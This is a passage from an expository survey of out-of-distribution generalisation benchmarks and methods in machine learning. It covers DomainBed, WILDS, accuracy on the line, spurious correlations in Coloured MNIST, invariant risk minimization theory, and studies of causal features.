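The original model divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and it had to learn from the data which were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly. A model that represents position imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

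With continuous coordinates, small errors build up as a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

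The remaining choice was how far back the model could look. Newton's laws need only the last two positions. For a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t),

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the gravitational force. Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. A model that sees only two positions therefore has to supply something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from the model's internal activity, where an R² of 1 means perfect recovery.

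| Positions the model can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model that saw 100 positions seems to have done what Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing the curve requires no knowledge of forces. This model also predicted positions far ahead more accurately than the model that saw fewer, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would have chosen the one that seems to fit ellipses.

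These results are evidence against reading the 2025 experiment as a limit on transformers in general. So are the taxi and Othello results, where transformers trained on random routes or games did far better than ones trained on shortest routes or championship play. Vafa and colleagues' narrower claim, that accurate prediction didn't guarantee a model had learned Newton's law, still holds. The Stanford model with the longer view is another example of this.

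The Stanford result is also narrower than its title suggests. Every orbit in its data circles a star of the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars have ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions don't reveal the star's mass, so they don't determine the planet's next position, and a model limited to two positions would fail there. The researchers who set that limit already knew what form Newton's laws take. Liu and colleagues measured the force inside their models but did not fine-tune the models on new tasks, so it remains open whether the models would use the force to generalise.

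For a single planet around a star of known mass, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions contain the same information. Position and velocity determine the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Both descriptions therefore treat the same histories as equivalent, so a test of equivalent histories can't show which one a model uses. The inductive bias probe for orbits used tasks that were linear functions of Newtonian quantities, so a model that stored the same state as an ellipse could have scored badly on them. Such a model would still need the distance to the sun, though, so this explains the five force laws less well than the blurred positions do.

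Predictions alone can separate the two descriptions only in a case where ellipses give the wrong answer, such as two planets heavy enough to pull each other off their elliptical paths. Vafa and colleagues left the pull between planets out of their simulations, and Liu and colleagues simulated only one planet at a time.

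## Benchmarks that test on data from a different source

In the taxi and planet experiments, researchers controlled every difference between the training data and the test data. A hospital that installs a tumour classifier has no such control over how its tissue samples differ from the training data. Some benchmarks reproduce this situation by testing a model on data from a source that supplied none of its training data, such as another hospital, another camera or a later year.

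These benchmarks are realistic because they use differences that already exist between data sources. A drop in accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence that a model might also do worse elsewhere. But real sources differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the drop, as with the animal classifier tested at unfamiliar places.

Artificial changes are easier to interpret, but results on them may not carry over to natural ones. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods worked well on existing images with artificial corruption, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural changes.

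### Tumour images from an unseen hospital

WILDS is a widely used collection of datasets in which the data changes naturally between training and testing. It includes satellite photographs, wildlife camera pictures, online comments and medical images. One of its datasets, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of small patches of breast cancer tissue samples from different hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains any tumour tissue. The training set has 302,436 patches, and the test set has 85,054 patches from a hospital that isn't in the training set. Much of the change comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph their samples.

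In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on these patches. Models that scored 95% on new patches from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on patches from the unseen hospital. As with the 100 copies of BERT, ordinary held-out accuracy barely predicted which models would fail.

The test assumes that the new hospital's cases are about as hard as the others. Some models got 95% of its patches right, so the patches can't be much harder in themselves, and the other models' failures must have a lot to do with what those models learned. We can't tell from the scores what they learned. A model may have used the shade of the stain as a cue for tumours, which would be a shortcut, or it may have looked for the right shapes but been unable to pick them out in an unfamiliar stain.

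Miller and colleagues looked for the source of the variation. It remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it. They also suggest that similarity between patches may contribute. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, and the 85,054 patches amount to far fewer independent observations. The test set also represents only one new hospital.

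### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Researchers have proposed many training methods that are meant to do better on data from new sources, including invariant risk minimization and Group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that these methods were hard to compare fairly because each paper used different datasets, networks and procedures. They built DomainBed, which runs every method under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several environments. The PACS dataset, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. DomainBed trains a model on all the environments but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment.

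Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the weight λ on the penalty in invariant risk minimization. A researcher who tries many settings and reports whichever does best on the test environment has let the test data shape the model. Some earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and compared three ways of picking one:

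- *Training environments*: pick the settings with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments.
- *Leave one out*: train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, do the same for each of the others, and pick the settings with the highest average.
- *Oracle*: pick the settings with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

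They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. Whichever way they picked the settings, none of the eight specialised methods beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. The table shows results for ordinary training and invariant risk minimization (IRM).

| How they picked the settings | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Ordinary, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
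|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that specialised methods might gain from the same improvements, so their result does not refute the earlier work. In 2025, *ODP-Bench* reported that no method had yet shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

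The averages hide a large difference on Coloured MNIST, a dataset of digits in which the link between colour and label reverses in one environment. With oracle selection, invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points on this dataset. On the other six, it averaged about 69%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

The same arithmetic as before explains the Coloured MNIST scores. When the environment with reversed colours is hidden, ordinary training learns colour and scores about 10%. When either of the other environments is hidden, the training data includes the reversed one, which largely cancels the link between colour and label, so the network learns shape and scores about 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to the 52.0% in the first row.

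Invariant risk minimization did no better in that row, probably because of how the settings were chosen. A penalty strong enough to suppress colour lowers accuracy in the training environments from about 85% to 75%, so choosing the settings with the highest accuracy in those environments rules it out, however well it would have worked on the test. Holding out one training environment to choose the settings doesn't help either, because Coloured MNIST has only two and the method needs at least two to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

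### New kinds of input and broken correlations

Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes how the image relates to the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in the other six, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not what they mean, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of shift that an earlier benchmark distinguished. In a *diversity shift*, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, such as a hospital with an unfamiliar stain, while the process that produces the labels stays the same. In a *correlation shift*, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses. This would happen if the training hospitals used a darker stain for most of their tumour samples and the test hospital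 used it mainly for healthy tissue.

Benchmarks built from real sources mostly test models on new kinds of data rather than on changed correlations. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a dataset with adjustable spurious correlations, notes that the satellite photographs in WILDS test models on later years without reversing any correlation found in training. In contrast, the Waterbirds test set removes the link between bird and background but contains no new kind of picture.

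The distinction helps explain DomainBed's result. Methods that suppress unstable cues can't help much when no cue is misleading, and they may lose accuracy by discarding useful features. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar pattern in medical data with artificial spurious correlations. The specialised methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, ordinarily trained models relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was reversed. Even then, the specialised methods fell well short of a model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

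### Accuracy on the line

If shortcuts were doing serious damage on these benchmarks, some models with high accuracy on the old source should do badly on the new one. Miller and colleagues looked for this across more than 3,000 trained models. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source and on data from another source, then plotted one against the other. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a rising line, a pattern they call *accuracy on the line*:

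Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Here a and b are constants for a given pair of sources, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, two models would both lose accuracy on the new source but keep their order. One that scored 80% on the old source would score about 63% on the new one, and one that scored 95% would score about 87%.

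The fit was often very close. Miller and colleagues tested 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and on a second set that other researchers had gathered in the same way, and found an R² of 0.995. R² was 0.984 for the satellite photographs. For the wildlife cameras, it was 0.881 among networks first trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 among the others. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along that line.

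The tumour patches and some artificial corruptions were exceptions. Elsewhere, improving a model's performance on the old source seems to be enough to improve it on the new one, which would make special methods for avoiding shortcuts largely unnecessary.

### Why the line is a poor test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't show whether a model avoids spurious correlations, because it doesn't contain the kind of change that would expose reliance on them.

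Coloured MNIST illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a model reads both cues perfectly and, when they disagree, follows colour in a share q of cases and shape in the rest. If following colour alone would be right in a share c of all cases, then

accuracy = 0.75 × (1 − q) + c × q.

In training, c averages 0.85, so accuracy rises from 75% to 85% as q goes from 0 to 1. The effect on new data depends on c there:

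| Colour rule's accuracy on the new source | Model that ignores colour | Model that always follows colour | Trend across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | Both accuracies rise together |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | New accuracy stays flat |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | New accuracy falls as old accuracy rises |

In the first row, the correlation has weakened but a model still scores higher by using colour, so the benchmark rewards the shortcut it is supposed to detect. The benchmark exposes the shortcut only if the correlation weakens so much that a model does worse by following colour than by ignoring it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that the correlations that do not come from causes of the label must reverse on the new source or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

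Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of source to reveal reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They then audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that such benchmarks could miss. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs had learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. On X-rays of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, the missing tube leads the model toward the wrong answer.

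The argument about what a benchmark needs is convincing, but what the line shows about a benchmark also depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model follows colour in half the cases where the cues disagree, and the models differ only in how well they read shapes. Better shape reading then raises accuracy on both sources by the same amount. The points lie exactly on a rising line even when the new source reverses the colours and every model scores 37.5 points lower on it. The networks in a typical comparison learn from the same data in similar ways, so they may rely on a cue to similar degrees. A rising line can therefore mean either that no cue misled the models or that one misled them all about equally.

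In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make accuracy on the new source fall as accuracy on the old one rises. So neither a rising nor a falling line shows whether a model uses a shortcut, and researchers still have to identify the cue.

Even when models with higher accuracy on the old source also do better on a new test set overall, they may do worse on some of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of such examples. They report that these groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. A search like this will find some examples by chance, but it is less likely to find groups that large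 whose members also have something recognisable in common, as these did. If they are right, a hospital could choose the model with the best overall accuracy and get worse results for a whole class of patients.

Averages across sources can also hide the worst case, as Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) warn in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. The 52% average on Coloured MNIST, for example, probably combines two good results with one far below chance.

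### Whether success on one test set predicts success on another

A model that does well on data from one new source may not do well on data from others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks for spurious correlations disagree substantially, and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether language models' generalisation results on one test set carry over to others.

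They fine-tuned two families of models, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute's OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model trained on at most 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. They then tested it on seven other datasets, including HANS, the collection of misleading word overlaps. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Chance is 50% throughout.

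| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B appears to generalise well when tested on MNLI, but it did no better than guessing on PAWS, where sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. OPT 30B and the model it was compared with score about the same on SNLI, MNLI and RTE, but OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS. Their ranking on one of these test sets therefore doesn't predict their ranking on all the others.

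Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether the scores on different test sets at least move together. Simple correlations would be misleading, because a model that is getting better at the task during training will usually improve on most of them at once. So they measured accuracy at many points in a training run and removed the part that accuracy on the training source could predict:

e_t = s_t − f(r_t).

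Here s_t is the accuracy on a new test set at point t, r_t is the accuracy on the training source at the same point, and f is a curve fitted to predict s_t from r_t. The remainder e_t is positive when the model does better on the new test set than f predicts. The *partial correlation* between two test sets is the correlation between their remainders. If it is high, a model that does better than predicted on one test set tends to do better than predicted on the other.

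The partial correlations between test sets showed no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference.

Some of this instability may be noise. The OPT models scored close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS at every size. When scores stay that close to chance, their changes are mostly random and won't correlate consistently with anything. The differences between the models in the table don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that one test set is a poor basis for a general claim.

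The study is also limited to models with up to about 30 billion parameters. It covers only one task, partly because other tasks lack suitable test sets. Its partial correlations describe how one model changes during training, so they don't directly measure whether one finished model will generalise better than another.

### What counts as new after training on the web

All these tests depend on the test data differing from the data the model learned from. This is easy to arrange when researchers train a network from scratch. But most models now go through *pretraining*, a long first stage of training on a large general collection, before researchers train them on their own dataset. A model may therefore have seen data from the test source during pretraining, even if the researchers' dataset contains none.

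The problem already affects DomainBed, where most networks are pretrained on ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that ImageNet consists largely of ordinary photographs, as do many of the supposedly unseen environments. They compared retraining only the last layer, which makes the result depend heavily on what the network learned from ImageNet, with retraining the whole network on the new dataset.

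On the photographs in PACS, a network with only its last layer retrained scored 97.7%, and one retrained in full scored 97.4%. On the sketches, which look much less like ImageNet pictures, the scores were 45.9% and 77.1%. So the network learned a lot about sketches from the training environments but hardly anything about photographs, which it could already recognise. Yu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that in many settings the test score mostly reflects pretraining rather than generalisation from the training environments.

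Retraining only the last layer may also have done well because retraining a whole network can distort good features and make it generalise worse, as Kumar and colleagues found in earlier work that Boglioni and colleagues cite. That could explain a case where retraining everything lowers the score. But the advantage of retraining only the last layer was usually larger for environments that resembled ImageNet more closely, which fits leakage better.

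Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend training from scratch or pretraining on images without their labels. When they tried pretraining without labels for another DomainBed dataset, Office-Home, retraining the last layer no longer beat retraining the whole network. But both scores were lower than before, so part of the change may be due to the network starting with weaker features.

Researchers can at least look through ImageNet's pictures, but it is far harder to inspect the training data of models trained on much of the web. Boglioni and colleagues call their seven test sets out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning examples. They don't know whether the pretraining data for OPT or OLMo2 included those test sets. Two methods for detecting this gave mostly inconclusive results, although they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data are public,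 but there are so many of them that searching was harder than the researchers had expected.

For models pretrained on web data, "out-of-distribution" means little unless the researcher states which training data the test differs from. Correlation shifts have the same problem. A tester can reverse a correlation found in the fine-tuning data, but nobody knows all the correlations in the web data, so the reversed one may have been common there.

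Uncertainty about whether a model has seen the test data makes its successes less informative, but affects its failures less. A model may do well on a test set because it has seen similar examples or even the answers, but prior exposure is unlikely to explain why OPT 30B scored at chance on PAWS.

Testing on data created after pretraining avoids part of the problem. Salaudeen and Chiou's group suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break correlations that had held for years. Records from after the event are certain to be new to a model trained before it, but they may still closely resemble older ones.

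## When the assumed invariant does not hold

Records made after a pandemic may also need different answers than older ones. In 2018, few doctors would have linked a sudden loss of smell to a dangerous infection, but by the end of 2020 it was a well-known sign of one. A model trained on the older records would get such cases wrong even if it had learned everything it could from them. Its low score would come from the change in what the symptom means, not from the model relying on a shortcut.

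All the tests described so far assume that the testers know the correct answer to every varied input. When they don't, they may mark a right answer wrong, or blame a model for missing a rule that no longer applies.

### Edits that change the correct answer

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. Researchers who study them usually run a kind of invariance test, in which they change an image by an amount too small to matter and expect the model to keep its answer. They define "too small" by setting a limit ε on the change. For example, ε = 0.4 can mean that each pixel may get lighter or darker by up to 0.4, where black is 0 and white is 1.

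Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that edits within such limits can turn one digit into another. In one case, changing only 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. They looked for edited images x* for which

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f gives the model's answer, O gives the answer people would give, and the last condition keeps the edit within the limit. A model that keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed is *excessively invariant*.

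To make such images, a program took a digit from MNIST, found the most similar image of a different digit, and used the difference between them to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people classified a mixture of edited and unaltered images. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. With ε = 0.4, 37% of the program's edits and 88% of the handmade ones were successful.

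The researchers tested these images on a model that was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for at least 87% of the ordinary test digits, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the program's edits, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the handmade edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a model that never changed its answer would.

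A tester who used the original labels as the answer key would have given this model 96% and marked down a model that recognised the new digit. On successful edits that changed only a few pixels, a network with no protection against adversarial examples gave the same label as people 80% of the time. Five protected networks did so between 27% and 58% of the time, though some of their defences were not designed for that kind of edit.

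Choosing a smaller ε doesn't remove the problem, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch. By a standard measure, the change is no larger than random noise that nobody would notice. They also prove that no simple measure can fix this. If a measure of distance always put an image closer to others of its own class than to any image of another class, a program could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled one. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

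An excessively invariant model can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST is so regular. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an image is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel don't remove that correlation. A model could therefore pass the invariance test by using a shortcut that still works after the edits.

### Sources that follow different rules

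When data come from several sources, the correct answer for the same input can differ between them. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so a household could qualify in one state while a household with an identical record in another did not. If the record leaves out the state, no single rule can predict both correctly.

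A variable missing from the records can have the same effect even when everyone follows the same rule. Suppose that at every hospital

recovery score = 50 + dose − 2 × severity,

but the records don't include severity. Hospital A has mild cases, with a severity of 2, and gives doses of around 2. Hospital B has severe cases, with a severity of 10, and gives doses of around 10. A patient on a dose of 6 would then score 52 at hospital A and 36 at hospital B.

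A higher dose helps within each hospital. But the typical patient scores 48 at hospital A and 40 at hospital B, so a line fitted to all the records together would slope downwards and suggest that the drug does harm. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which a *hidden confounder* (an unrecorded variable that affects both the input and the outcome) differed between environments. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and methods designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimization and Group DRO, behaved similarly. The regression recovered the right direction when the researchers added summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of its inputs.

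In the hospital example, the corresponding rule is 50 + dose − 2 × (the hospital's average dose). It correctly gives two patients on the same dose different predictions if their hospitals have different average doses. A tester who treated those patients as an invariance pair would mark it wrong. The rule works at a new hospital only if someone first collects a batch of records there and the average dose still tracks severity. If the new hospital gave high doses to mild cases, the rule would fail.

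### What it costs to ignore a surface feature

A spurious feature can still be useful wherever its link to the answer holds. In the Coloured MNIST training environment where colour matches 90% of the labels, the colour rule scores 90% and the shape rule 75%. Using both cues can't beat 90%, because colour is right three times out of four when they disagree. A model that uses shape alone therefore scores 15 points lower than one that uses colour while the link holds.

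If the link reverses, so that colour matches only 10% of the labels, ignoring colour gains 65 points. Suppose a model meets the 90% condition in a share p of its uses and the reversed condition in the rest. Following colour then has an average accuracy, in percent, of

90p + 10(1 − p),

which is higher than 75 if p is above about 0.81. A developer who expects reversals to be rare and cares about average accuracy has a good reason to use colour. One who has to avoid the worst case should ignore it. Calling the use of colour a mistake therefore assumes something about where the model will work.

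Reddy and colleagues separate the two considerations with measures from information theory. Write I(A; B) for the *mutual information* between A and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If Φ is a feature, Y the label and E the environment, then

informativeness = I(Φ; Y),

variation = I(Φ; E | Y).

Variation measures how much the feature still depends on the environment once we know the label, and invariance is the negative of variation. The table gives the values for Coloured MNIST in bits, calculated for environments of equal size.

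| Feature | Informativeness in training | Variation, two training environments | Variation, with the test environment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

In the training data, colour is twice as informative as shape and almost as stable. Its full instability appears only in the test environment. The training data therefore provides very little evidence against colour for a method that weighs informativeness against variation, which is why the strength of the penalty matters so much in invariant risk minimization.

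Informativeness also gives a stricter standard for datasets. In a *competency problem*, no simple feature, such as a single word, should be informative about the label on its own, so any correlation between one word and the label counts as a flaw in the data. This standard makes sense for testing whether a model can combine words, because a model that uses only the word "wonderful" will misclassify "hardly wonderful".

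But the standard can also misclassify features that belong to the structure as surface features. "Wonderful" usually appears in positive reviews because it helps make them positive, and replacing it with "awful" usually changes the correct answer. A word that predicts the label is therefore not necessarily a surface feature. The tester still has to check whether changing the word would change the correct answer.

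### Too few environments

Comparing environments can expose an unstable feature only if the environments differ in the right ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments this takes in a simple model. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1. Its structural features have mean yμ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment, and its spurious features have mean yμ_e, where μ_e depends on the environment. The input is a linear mixture of the two kinds of feature.

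Let d be the number of spurious dimensions, meaning the number of separate spurious features. With unlimited data from each of E environments, the theorem gives two cases for linear predictors:

- If E is greater than d, any useful predictor that meets the invariance condition relies only on structural features, apart from rare coincidences.
- If E is d or less, and the averages μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor meets the condition while using spurious features. It also has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only structural ones.

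So ten spurious dimensions require eleven environments, and with ten or fewer the training objective prefers the wrong predictor.

For example, suppose two spurious features, the brightness and contrast of a scan, have these averages for ill patients and the same averages with the opposite sign for healthy ones, with the same spread everywhere.

| Hospital | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
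| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −4 |

With data from hospitals A and B alone, neither brightness nor contrast looks invariant, because the best weight for each differs between the hospitals. Their sum looks invariant because its average for ill patients is 4 at both. A predictor that uses the sum would pass the check but misread most scans at hospital C, where the sum's relationship to illness is reversed.

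Training on hospital C as well would have shown that the sum is not invariant. Each environment adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy, and three equations in two unknowns usually have no solution.

Benchmarks seldom have many environments. PACS has four (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Holding one out for testing leaves three for training, which is enough for only two spurious dimensions in this model. The four styles surely differ in more than two ways. The theorem doesn't apply directly to these images, because they are not linear mixtures of features, but dropping the linear assumption weakens the guarantee.

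For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only structural features near the training data and relies on spurious ones everywhere else. It differs from the ideal predictor on at most a share

exp(−d × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

of the training inputs, where ε is a number above 1 that sets how far "near" extends. With 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, the share is about four in a million, so a test on data from the training environments would almost never reveal the difference. In a sufficiently distant environment where the spurious correlations reverse, the predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs.

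This result shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training will find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a model can in effect memorise each one. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, the same images can appear in every environment, and the method worked fairly well.

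More data from the same places can't replace more places. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, derived an upper limit on a model's average error in new environments, assuming that the old and new ones are random draws from the same population. The limit adds several terms to the training error. One of them is

3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of training environments and the limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. The number of examples in each environment doesn't appear in this term. For a probability of 90%, the term alone is above 1 when there are 16 environments or fewer, so the limit says nothing, because in this setting the error can't exceed 1. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 1,660 environments. Limits of this kind are very cautious, and models often do much better. But someone who has data from three hospitals needs some other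 reason to expect good results at a fourth.

### When more than one invariant fits

Even with enough environments, several predictors may count as invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which we can think of as blood tests that come back positive, negative or inconclusive. At every hospital, a conclusive result from either test is right 65% of the time, and an inconclusive result gives no information. The hospitals differ only in how often the second test is inconclusive and in how best to combine the two results. Because the best combination varies, an invariant predictor can use either test but not both.

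Both single-test predictors satisfy the definition at every hospital, but their accuracy differs. The first test is inconclusive for a third of patients at every hospital. The second is inconclusive for a share of 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the hospital. On the researchers' measure of loss, the first predictor always scores 0.47 and the second scores 0.47 + 0.09θ. The table converts these losses to accuracy.

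| θ | Second test inconclusive | Accuracy using the first test | Accuracy using the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/12 | 17% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 83% | 60% | 52.5% |

If θ is negative at every training hospital, invariant risk minimization will select the second test, because it has the lower training loss. At a hospital where θ is 1/4, that test is barely better than guessing. The method has still found a true invariant, because a test result means the same thing there as it did in training. The failure comes from assuming that a predictor whose meaning is stable must also have stable accuracy.

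A further problem is that the version of the method researchers actually run accepts some predictors that fail the full definition, because it checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would improve them. Kamath and colleagues calculated the results for a case where the digit's shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time. Colour indicates the correct label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table shows the loss of the best solution under each objective. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of 0.50.

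| Objective | Training, colour right 80% | Training, colour right 75% | Test, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariance, full definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariance, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Adding more training environments wouldn't change its choice as long as colour was right at least 72% of the time in each.

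All three solutions follow shape when the cues disagree, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in confidence, which a tester who counted correct answers would not see. When the researchers trained real networks on this problem, the practical version did about as badly as ordinary training, but not worse.

### Do causal features carry over better?

The usual argument for causal features is that the way causes produce an effect stays the same when other things change. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They drew on existing research to classify each task's features by their causal relation to the outcome. In the task of predicting diabetes, they classified education and former smoking as causal. They classified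 obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

The researchers then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them on a domain not used in training. On all 16 tasks, models with every available feature did best in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less from the old domains to the new one than that of models with only causal features. Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks where they could test this.

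The comparison with the strictly causal features is less informative than it looks. For predicting deaths in hospital, the full set had 7,491 features and the causal set had five. On seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. These models had lost most of the evidence, which would weaken their predictions whether or not the remaining features were causal.

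The broader, arguably causal set is a fairer test. Models that used it still did no better in new domains than models with all the features, but on 15 of the 16 tasks there was no detectable difference in how much accuracy the two lost. So the study gives good evidence that restricting a model to causal features didn't help on these data, and weaker evidence that non-causal features make a model more stable.

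Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the data didn't meet the conditions of the causal argument. They re-examined three of the tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage over using only the causal ones. Many causal features, including place of birth and race in the task of predicting income, were among those with the least stable relation to the answer, while for many non-causal features the relation hardly changed. They suggest that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or unrecorded variables disturbed the relations.

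They also ran a simulation with the formula

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

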